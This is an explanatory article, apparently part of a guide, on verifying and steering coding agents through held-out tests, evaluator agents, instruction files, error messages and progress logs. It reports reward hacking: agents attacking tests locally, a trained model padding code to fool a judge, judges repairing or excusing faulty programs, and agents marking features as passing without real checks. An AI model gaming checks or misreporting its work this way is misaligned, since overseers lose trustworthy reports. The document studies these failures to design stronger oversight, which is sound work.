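Restricting the network can interfere with ordinary programming work, which routinely involves looking up documentation and installing packages. A developer can install the packages in advance, save the documentation as files and allow only the connections the task requires. Restricting the network protects mainly against an agent finding a published solution, so it matters most for work on well-known software. It does not stop an agent from attacking the tests on its own machine. In SWE-Marathon, every shortcut in the audited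 runs took place entirely on the agent's machine, although 14 of the 20 tasks allowed internet access.

Clear requirements may also make agents less likely to cheat. In *EvilGenie* (2025), reward hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

The developer should hold out some of the tests, since visible scores can be far too high, as Zhao and colleagues found in SpecBench. How many to hold out depends on how precisely the developer needs to know the result's quality. If a program passes 80% of 50 held-out tests, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and with 20 tests it is about 18. This assumes that the tests fail independently, but real tests often fail together, so the true margins are wider.

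The visible tests still need to include every kind of check that the held-out tests make. One SWE-Marathon agent, working on a program that runs WebAssembly code, reported 34,212 passes and no failures on its own version of the tests. It then failed the official tests, which included invalid code that the program should have rejected. If the agent had seen even a few tests of that kind, it would have known that the program had to reject invalid code.

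Held-out tests also become less useful the more they are used. If a developer restarts the agent whenever one fails and keeps the version that passes the most, the held-out tests guide the work just as the visible ones do. It is better to run them only at milestones. When one fails, the developer can tell the agent which requirement it violated without revealing the input. If that isn't enough, they can make the test visible and write a new held-out one, such as a refund on day 75 in place of the one on day 60.

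## Checking what tests cannot express

Suppose the refund function passes every visible and held-out test, and the agent then builds the page where the shop's staff enter returns. The page might show the confirm button in pale grey on white. It might ask for the number of days since purchase, when the staff only have a receipt with a date. The code behind it might repeat the 90-day rule in six files, so whoever changes the rule next year will probably miss one. And the agent might have written its own rounding function when the shop's code already had one.

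Tests can only partly check for faults of appearance, ease of use, maintainability and fit with the rest of the codebase. For example, a program can measure the contrast between text and background, and a *linter*, which checks source code for poor style and likely mistakes, can find repeated code. But no test has an expected value for "clear" or "easy to change". *The Verification Horizon* points out that a fix that removes the cause of a bug and one that only hides the symptom can pass the same tests.

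A programmer who sits with the agent notices such things. For unattended runs, some developers give the job to a second model.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes how agents at Anthropic, where he works, built complete web applications from prompts of one to four sentences. (His "harness" is the agent scaffold.) He used three agents with separate instructions:

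1. The *planner* expands the prompt into a full specification. It describes what the product should do and leaves out most technical details, because a wrong detail at this stage would spread to everything built on it.
2. The *generator* picks one feature, and proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The *evaluator* reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. Rajasekaran calls the result a "sprint contract", a sprint being the work on one feature.
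3. The generator writes the code, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, using a tool called Playwright that lets it click, type and take screenshots. It tries the features as a user would, and also checks the server's responses and the contents of the database.
5. The evaluator grades the sprint on the bugs it found and on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score. If the work falls short on any of them, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed report.

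Agreeing on the criteria before any code exists has the same advantage as writing tests first. The contracts that listed them were detailed. The one for a level editor in a game-making program had 27 criteria, such as letting the user fill a rectangle with tiles by dragging the mouse.

The generator also checks its own work, but Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praise what they have made even when a person can see it is mediocre. This is worst for design, where no test can show they are wrong. He doesn't establish the cause, but one likely reason is that the agent's context window is full of its own arguments for its choices.

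Rajasekaran says a separate evaluator, being a model itself, tends to grade other models' work generously. His early evaluators tested superficially, and when they did find real problems, they then reasoned that the problems were minor and approved the work. He read their logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote the instructions, and it took several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. He considers tuning a separate evaluator much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

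### One prompt, two programs

Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the three-agent system the same one-sentence prompt to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Playing a game | characters appear but ignore the controls | works |
| Other defects he noticed | wasted screen space, unclear order of steps | character overlaps a platform, a wall too high to jump, unclear order of steps |

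The single agent's program looked finished, but the connection between the characters a user designs and the code that runs the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this.

In the longer run, the evaluator found that the rectangle tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the mouse movement. It also found that the Delete key didn't remove certain objects, and that the server mistook the word "reorder" in a web address for the number of an animation frame. Two of Rajasekaran's colleagues said in a talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), that this last kind of bug had passed the unit tests, which check small parts of the code.

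The comparison is a developer's own case study, with one run of each kind. The person who built the system also judged the results, knowing which run had produced each one. The three-agent run had 22 times the budget and a planner that turned the prompt into 16 features, so it is unclear how much the evaluator contributed. A fairer test would let a single agent work from the same specification until it had also spent $200.

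A later run gives a better idea of what the evaluator itself costs. With Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator inspect the whole application after each long round of building. The task was a music production program that runs in the browser:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| Building, three rounds | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
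| Evaluation, three rounds | 25 minutes | $10.39 |

Evaluation took only 8% of the money, though the repairs it prompted account for some of the building cost. After the first round, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline, which the specification required. After the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone, which was true of fewer tasks with Opus 4.6.

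### Three judges from the Qwen Team

The Qwen Team needed judges of this kind to train its models, and measured how well they worked. The simplest, a *rubric judge*, receives screenshots of a web page and its source code, and scores the page from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist. The checklists average 26 items and cover function, content, visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

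A screenshot shows a page in only one state, so the rubric judge can't see whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. The judge has to infer this from the code, which makes it exploitable. When the team trained a model using rewards from judges that looked only at code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code because that raised its scores.

The *browser judge* removes much of this weakness. One model lists the clicks, scrolls and keystrokes needed to try the page's features. A program performs them in a real browser and records the result, and a judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist. In training with this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team explains that the reward now depends on how the page behaves instead of on its source code, which is slightly overstated because this judge also reads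 the code.

The browser judge plans every action before the first click to save money and avoid accumulating errors. Unlike Rajasekaran's evaluator, it therefore can't investigate anything odd that comes up along the way.

For whole programs, the team built a *codebase judge*, an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, explores the repository, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The three judges differ in how directly the team compared them with people:

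| Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | people's verdicts on pages by eight models | similar ranking of the models, but agreement on only 34% to 41% of single comparisons |
| Browser | people, indirectly | training on pages it selected raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84 |
| Codebase | the original projects' unit tests | best version chosen for 70% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |

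The rubric judge ranks the models much as people do even though it makes errors on single pages, because each model's position rests on hundreds of pages and many of those errors cancel out. Its ranking has a Kendall correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 with the human ranking. Kendall's measure is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. Eight models form 28 pairs, so the judge and the people agreed on 24 or 25 of them.

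The figure of 34% to 41% agreement with people presumably includes ties, since a coin toss would agree half the time if every comparison had a winner. It is poor in any case, and it is the more relevant figure for a developer who wants to know whether a single page is good.

The browser judge's result is encouraging but doesn't show how often the judge agrees with a person about a particular page. Its scores also vary between runs. When it scored the same recordings five times, a model's rating moved by up to 26 points, and the two models being compared were only about 40 points apart.

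The codebase judge chose among up to four versions of each program, so its 70% success rate is clearly better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Its absolute grades are less reliable. Programs that Claude Opus 4.7 gave a passing score of 8 or higher averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests, though some of those tests may have been too strict. More fundamentally, agreement with unit tests can't show that the judge can accurately assess what those tests leave out.

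Early versions of the codebase judge read the code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the whole program didn't start. Sometimes the judge fixed bugs before grading the program, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, instructions against the later problems raised the share of correct choices from 57.9% to 67.4%. But an evaluator can have too many rules. A further version with long lists of prohibited commands lowered the share to 59.6%.

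### What maintainers would merge

The best evidence on whether people accept work that passes its tests comes from METR (2026). In this study, published in March, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

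METR mixed 47 human patches that the projects had merged in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so reviewers evidently often disagree even about sound work. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models' adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test pass rates, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test pass rates from one model to the next, but METR considers this finding weak because it depends on which models are included.

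Stronger tests could have caught some of the failures behind this gap. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for functional errors. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The study has other limitations. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would inflate the 68% and make the agents look worse. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the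 agents.

There is less evidence on newer models. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports on FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%. This result doesn't show how it would do on ordinary work, and stronger models have come out since.

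### Who reviews agents' work in practice

Most projects don't review agents' work as closely as METR's maintainers did. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 *pull requests* (proposed changes that a project can merge or reject) by agents in popular repositories. By its counts, only 12,975 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of these, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

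Review by agents alone seems less useful than review by people. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only agents had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. But people may choose to review the more promising changes, so this doesn't prove that their reviews improved the code. The study also examined 98 unmerged pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60% of them, less than about a third of the review comments were useful.

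Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially about things they can't see by reading the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. The tests that came with such changes often also passed on the old, slow code, and reviewers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejected cases. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of agents' attempts to tidy up code, many of which introduced new linter warnings. Reviewers' time is better used on questions that linters and performance measurements can't answer.

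### Is the evaluator just another test to beat?

Like a test suite, an evaluator is only a proxy for what the client wants, so an agent that revises its work until the evaluator accepts it may meet the evaluator's criteria but not the client's.

The model that the Qwen Team trained on screenshots and source code learned to pad its code. A milder problem can arise without any training. In a web design experiment, Rajasekaran had a generator revise each page 5 to 15 times in response to an evaluator's criticism. Scores generally rose, but he regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The generator could read the grading criteria, and the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made its designs look more alike.

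Developers can make an evaluator less likely to accept bad work in several ways, though none removes the problem. One is to have it judge the running software, because code can look impressive and still do nothing, while a recording that plays back is harder to fake. However, the evaluator checks only the features it tries, and bugs remained in deeply nested features of Rajasekaran's game maker. It also can't judge output it can't perceive. Prabaker and Wilson report that the music program worked well but the music was poor, which the evaluator couldn't detect because Claude can't hear. Using the software also doesn't show whether its code will be easy to maintain. Someone still has to read the code to judge that, and if a model does the reading, padding can again lead it to rate the code too highly.

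The evaluator should also start with a fresh context window, so that it sees the specification and the software but not the generator's reasons for thinking the work is good. This doesn't help with blind spots that the two agents share. Using a different model as the evaluator may reduce the overlap, but perhaps not by much, since combining the test suites of three companies' models in *TestSuiteBench* detected few additional faults. A separate context doesn't guarantee independence either. The codebase judge, for example, made excuses for the program. A developer can at least keep an evaluator's repairs out of the graded work by giving the evaluator a copy and grading the original.

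Evaluators need recalibration as well. A person grades some of the same work without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, compares the grades with the verdicts, and corrects the evaluator's instructions or examples. As with mutants, it is best to set some of the graded work aside for a final check. Calibration can only match the evaluator to the grader's taste, and the grader may not be the client. Calibration also goes out of date. The Qwen Team argues that an evaluator calibrated on weak programs may fail to tell good ones apart, so it has to improve along with the generator. That is plausible, but the team hasn't yet tested such a loop with its codebase judge.

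The last safeguard is for people to check a sample of the work that the evaluator approved. The sample has to be random, because a person who picks the changes that look suspicious learns little about the others. If a share *q* of the approved changes is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose a person checks 20 approved changes and finds nothing wrong. If 14% of all approved changes were bad, a sample of 20 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none, so the true share is probably below 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 changes with no problems, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

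Sampling therefore works well for discovering that an evaluator is too lenient, but not for catching rare, serious mistakes. A person needs to review every change that could lose money or delete data. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as bad, as METR's maintainers did about patches their own projects had merged. When the sample includes a bad change, the reviewer can add it to the evaluator's examples and should recheck similar changes that the evaluator has already approved.

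Developers can't treat users' silence as a substitute for this checking. The Qwen Team analysed conversations between engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 77% of the engineers' messages contained no verdict on the assistant's work, 20% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Most engineers moved on to the next request when the work was acceptable, but someone who hasn't yet noticed a fault does the same.

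## Making the repository and the running program readable to the agent

Suppose the shop's manager and a developer agree in a chat channel that only supervisors may approve refunds above 10,000 cents. A new employee would probably hear this from a colleague. The coding agent can't open the chat, so it builds a returns page where anyone can approve any refund. An evaluator that works from the same documents as the agent will accept the page.

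In *Harness engineering*, the account of agent-built software that Böckeler reviewed, OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) argues that whatever an agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist". This applies to more than instructions. An agent may undo a design decision if nobody recorded the reason for it. If the program sends its error reports to a monitoring service that the agent can't open, the agent has to guess why the program crashed.

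### A million lines without hand-written code

Lopopolo's team made it a rule that people would write no code. The project started in late August 2025 with an empty repository. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

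Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on the environment rather than the model. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex add it to the repository.

The team began with one long instruction file, AGENTS.md, which Codex reads at the start of every session. Lopopolo says the file crowded out the task and the code, made everything seem equally important, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents, such as design decisions, product specifications and a description of the architecture. An agent reads the map and then opens the documents it needs for its task. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated content.

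For complex work, the agents also keep a plan in the Git repository, with a log of progress and decisions. A later agent can then find out what an earlier one decided and why.

The team made the running program readable too. Each change gets its own copy of the application, with its own logs and measurements, so an agent doesn't mistake the effects of another agent's work for its own. The agent can control a browser, take snapshots of the page before and after it tries a feature, and read any errors. If something is wrong, it edits the code, restarts its copy and tries again. Single runs often last more than six hours.

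The code in each area of the product is divided into the same layers in a fixed order, from basic data types to the user interface, and custom linters reject any dependency that violates this order. Other linters enforce naming, log formats and a maximum file size. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the fault. Lopopolo says that companies usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a project written by agents needs it early.

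For the same reason, the team preferred stable, widely used outside components, which models tend to know well from training. It sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public library when the original was hard to inspect. The rewritten code is easier for the agent to understand, but the project has more code to maintain.

### How a start-up time becomes checkable

In one of Lopopolo's example prompts, the agent must make sure the service starts in under 800 milliseconds. An agent that can only read code can remove whatever looks slow, but it won't know whether it has reached the target. OpenAI's agents can query logs (records of events), metrics (measurements such as durations), and *traces* (records that divide one operation into timed steps called *spans*).

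Here is how this might work, with invented figures. The agent starts its copy of the application, queries the start-up time and gets 1,240 milliseconds. The trace shows that most of this time goes into building a search index. The agent changes the code to build the index in the background, restarts the application and queries again:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 90 ms | 90 ms |
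| Connect to the database | 210 ms | 210 ms |
| Build the search index | 780 ms | in the background |
| Load the pages | 160 ms | 160 ms |
| Total start-up time | 1,240 ms | 460 ms |

Somebody still has to define when the service has started. If the program itself records the moment it is ready, an agent can meet the target by recording that moment earlier. It is safer for the harness to measure the time from launching the program to receiving a correct answer to a real request. Start-up times also vary, so the harness could start the program 20 times on the same machine and require at least 19 starts to take less than 800 milliseconds. Continuous integration can run this test after every change.

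The target can also be too narrow. In the example, someone who searches immediately after start-up may have to wait for the index. Another of Lopopolo's prompts requires every span in four important user journeys to take at most two seconds. That would limit this wait if one of the journeys includes a search.

### One company's account of its own product

No second team built the same product without the map, the logs or the linters, so it is impossible to tell which of these helped, or by how much. Lopopolo says the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but this is the team's own estimate. The counts of lines and pull requests measure how much code the agents wrote, not how well it works. Böckeler notes that the account lacks verification of behaviour, and that OpenAI, which sells the coding agent that built the product, has an interest in people believing that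 AI can maintain code.

Lopopolo writes that Codex can now take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change, but he warns against assuming this will work elsewhere without a similar investment in the repository and its tools. He also doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

This project started from nothing, so older ones may benefit less. Böckeler doubts that adding such controls to an old codebase would always be worth it. She compares it to running an automatic code checker on a project for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

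### Do instruction files help?

Researchers have tested some of these ideas separately, especially the instruction file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found instruction files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md (the name Claude Code uses) in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Companies that make agents encourage developers to write these files and often recommend including a project overview.

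*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. The agents worked with no instruction file, a model-generated one or, in the 12 projects, the developers' own.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured how long Codex took to reproduce 124 small changes, but not whether its code was correct. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. The table compares runs that had an instruction file with runs that had none:

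| Study and type of file | Tasks solved | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated | down 0.5% and 2% | cost up 20% and 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' own | up 2.4% | cost up by at most 19% |
| Lulla and colleagues, developers' own | not measured | median time down 29% |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 53% → 56% | no significant change |
| Khatri, Codex | 59% → 57% | no significant change |

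None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites Gloaguen and colleagues as finding that the files tend to reduce success, but the Gloaguen team's results don't support that. They do show that the developers' own files worked significantly better than generated ones. Khatri's study is so small that it would often have missed even a difference of 30 percentage points.

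The results on cost conflict, even though both Gloaguen and colleagues and Lulla and colleagues used Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. Task size may be one reason. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, and half of the runs without a file took less than 99 seconds, so a few hints about where to look could save a large share of the time. The two studies also measured different things. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the median amount of text Codex wrote fell by 17%, but the median total, including the text it read, rose slightly.

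Overviews don't seem to help agents find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before first opening a file that the human programmer had changed, and instruction files did not meaningfully reduce this number. Presumably an agent can find the same information by searching the code.

The agents did follow specific instructions. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

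Khatri examined runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent built a complete optimisation but introduced a bug that no instruction file would have prevented. But one project's file usefully warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, which an agent couldn't easily see in the code. With this file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment.

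An agent can't use what it can't read, but the file should contain only what the agent needs and can't work out from the code, such as the limit on who may approve refunds. The studies may underestimate how much such files help, because they measure success with tests. Many instructions concern naming, style or architecture, and code can pass the tests without following them.

### Is a short file better?

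McMillan tested whether the length of an instruction file affects compliance in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code. Each file included a rule to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment, and the rest was ordinary project guidance. Agents followed the rule in 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65% with 100 lines, 68% with 250 and 64% with 500. These differences are not statistically significant. The rule's position in the file had no detectable effect either, nor did a contradiction in a second file.

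This is evidence against the common advice to keep instruction files short, at least if the aim is to get agents to obey them. But a long file is still harder to keep correct, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping it short. OpenAI's original manual may also have been much longer than 500 lines, and a rule about a comment is easier to follow than most rules.

One weakness of a map is that the agent has to open the documents it points to. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. In Khatri's study, agents given a set of documents to consult as needed, instead of one file, solved no more tasks than the others.

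Agents ignored a trivial rule about a third of the time, whatever the length of the file, which is perhaps the most important result. Compliance ranged from 45% to 84% depending on the task, and tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session. A developer who can't accept violations of a rule needs something stronger than a written instruction.

### Instructions that are no longer true

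Agents can also follow instructions too faithfully. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files described outdated conventions. For example, a file might specify `print` for messages when all the existing code used Python's logging system. Agents then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu think this happens because the scaffold gives the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output lower than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an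 agent.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the disagreement. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed.

However, the file was always the outdated source in this experiment. If a team has just decided to replace `print` with logging, the file is right and the code is old, and an agent following the same sentence would keep using `print`. The team could avoid this by stating that the code is in transition and specifying which convention new code should use. Either way, the agent should report the conflict so that someone can correct the file or the code.

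### From written rules to automatic checks

An outdated linter rule is easier to notice than an outdated sentence. If a linter required `print`, it would reject every module that used logging, so the team would have to update the rule when it switched to logging.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns instruction files into automatic checks. A model divides the file into separate rules and, where possible, writes a small program to enforce each one. Some programs inspect the code, some trace dependencies between modules, and others block forbidden commands before they run. For rules that need judgement, a model gives a warning instead.

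On 300 SWE-bench tasks, agents that got feedback from these checks finished without a detected violation in 88.3% of cases, compared with 67.0% for agents that had only the written file. They also solved 57.3% of the tasks, compared with 53.0%. Plain-language feedback from a model that reviewed the code did not help. Agents that received it finished without a detected violation in 50.3% of cases and solved 52.3% of the tasks.

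The compliance figures are biased towards the automatic checks, because the same checks guided the agents and judged the results. The checks also make mistakes. When people examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, they agreed with about 83%. Sharma deliberately interprets unclear rules strictly, so if a file says to use one package manager, the tool blocks all the others. A developer should read the generated checks before an unattended run, since a false alarm can block an action the agent needs to take.

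### A poor and a good error message

Suppose the returns page has to show when a customer bought an item, and the agent reads the date straight from the database. In this shop's code, pages may get data only through a service layer, which checks who is allowed to see it. A linter could report the violation like this:

```
ERROR: layer violation (rule 12)
```

The agent has to find out which file breaks the rule, what rule 12 is and what to do instead. It might copy the database query into the page and delete the import. The linter, which checks only imports, would then pass the code even though the page still bypasses the service layer.

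Here is a better message for the same violation:

```
ERROR src/ui/returns_page.py:14: page imports database code (src/db/orders.py)
Rule: pages get data through src/service, which checks who may see it.
Fix: call get_purchase_date() in src/service/orders.py instead.
If no function there fits, add one. Do not copy the query into the page.
```

The agent can go straight to line 14 and call a function that already exists. The reason for the rule also helps it with cases the message doesn't mention. For example, it knows that any new service function it writes must check the user's permissions. The fault and its location are on the same line as the word ERROR, as in the test logs of Carlini's compiler project.

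Some evidence suggests that specific messages help. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models access to a compiler reduced the number of faulty solutions from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by 75% and references to things that don't exist fell by 87%, which were among the largest reductions. For both kinds of error, the compiler's messages clearly identify the line and the fault.

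In a separate experiment, Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, varied only the wording of the message. Their agents worked through a fixed set of tools, such as one for logging in and one for placing an order, and had no terminal. The table shows how often five OpenAI models recovered from different errors:

| Message | Number in the wrong format | Login expired | Permission missing | Too many requests |
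|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 83% | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause only | 79% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and the tool to call | 82% | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and an impossible step | 81% | 45% | 0% | 8% |

The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the agent's own call was wrong, because the agent could see its mistake. Suggesting a fix helped most when the agent had no other way to know what to do. Giving the correct cause without a fix could even be harmful. When agents hit a request limit, those told only that the operation had failed recovered more than half the time, while those told about the limit usually gave up.

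When the login had expired, bad advice was worse than none. Some messages told the agent to run a terminal command, which it couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra had a login tool that would have solved the problem, but it recovered in 6% of cases after these messages, compared with 75% when the message gave only the cause. A coding agent with a terminal could have tried the command, so these percentages don't apply directly to linters. But a linter message can also suggest something impossible, for example by recommending `get_purchase_date` after someone has renamed it.

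Developers can test error messages like any other part of the environment. For each linter rule, they can keep a small example that breaks it, give an agent the example and the message, and check whether the agent repairs the code without bypassing the rule.

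## Keeping a project on course across many sessions

Good instructions and clear error messages help an agent within a session. But suppose the shop wants a complete returns system, with staff pages, supervisor approval and customer emails. The work won't fit in one context window, so it takes dozens of sessions.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares work across many sessions to a project staffed by engineers who work in shifts, none of whom knows what happened on the shift before. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop and asked it to build a copy of the chat website claude.ai. At first, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through. The agent in the next session found a half-written feature with no notes, guessed what it was for, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later, an agent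 would see that several features already worked and declare the project finished.

The scaffold already used *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic found that the summaries don't always give the agent clear instructions for the rest of the work.

Agents without notes also repeat work. They figure out again how to start the application, or retry a repair that an earlier agent rejected. An agent that starts a new feature without checking that the old ones still work may be building on a broken program, which usually makes the fault harder to find.

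### A list of features that all start as failing

Anthropic's solution gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. The post calls the first agent the initializer and the later ones coding agents, but they have the same tools and differ only in that prompt. The initializer doesn't try to build the application. It writes three files and saves them in the project's git history:

- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application
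- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each agent has done
- a list of features that expands the user's short prompt, with every feature marked as failing

For the copy of claude.ai, the list had over 200 features. An invented entry for the shop's returns system might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Refunds above 10000 cents need a supervisor",
  "steps": [
    "Log in as a shop assistant",
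    "Enter the return of a 12000-cent coat bought 5 days ago",
    "Check that the page asks for a supervisor's approval",
    "Check that the database contains no refund yet",
    "Log in as a supervisor and approve the return",
    "Check that the database now contains a refund of 12000 cents"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Each later session then follows the same routine:

1. Check which folder the agent is in, because it may edit only the files there.
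2. Read the progress file and the recent git history.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. Start the application with `init.sh` and test the basics. In the claude.ai copy, the agent opened a new chat, sent a message and checked that it got a reply. If something is broken, repair it first.
5. Build the one feature and try it in a browser, as a user would.
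6. If it works, mark it as passing. Commit the code to git with a clear description and add a summary to the progress file.

The list makes it hard to declare the project finished early, because any agent can see that 150 features are still failing. Working on one feature at a time keeps the agent from running out of context halfway through the application. The commits also let an agent return to the last working version if a change goes wrong.

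Anthropic told the coding agents to change only the `passes` field in the list. Suppose an agent can't get the fourth step of the supervisor entry to work because its program pays the refund before anyone approves it. If the agent could edit the entry, it could delete that step and mark the feature as passing. The next agent would see a complete feature and would have to search the git history to find the missing step. Anthropic stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. The format doesn't prevent such edits, but a developer can add a small script that rejects any commit that changes a field other than `passes`.

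The `passes` field is still only the agent's own claim. Without explicit instructions, Claude tended to mark features as complete after running unit tests or sending the server a few requests, and failed to notice when they didn't work for a user. Anthropic says that browser tools improved performance dramatically, though it gives no figures. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through these tools, and features that used the boxes tended to have more bugs. Course notes by WalkingLabs recommend a stricter version in which the agent can only request a check, and the scaffold runs it and changes the status.

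A fixed list can also preserve a mistake. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the initializer could list hundreds of features and force later agents to carry out its bad design decisions. A coding agent therefore needs a way to report that an entry is wrong, and a person or a separate planning agent can then decide whether to change it.

Prabaker and Wilson recommend recording in the progress file what the agent tried, which bug turned up, what it did about the bug and whether that worked, each with the time. A second document describes the project as it is now. The next agent can then check the progress file for approaches that have already failed, and learn how the program works from the description without reading the whole file.

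Anthropic's post describes the company's own experience and doesn't compare runs with and without each file. It covers only web applications and leaves open whether several specialised agents would do better than one general agent.

### How projects drift

Even with good records, a project can *drift*, or gradually depart from its intended behaviour or design through changes that each seemed acceptable. One cause is that agents copy existing patterns. Lopopolo writes that Codex repeats those already in the repository, including poor ones, so a shortcut from one session can become the convention in the next.

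An experiment that measures drift has to make agents build on their own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. One problem is to write a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that writes Python-specific code everywhere in the first stage has to rewrite much of it later. Each stage begins in a fresh session with only the new specification and the files left by the previous stage, and the agent never sees the tests.

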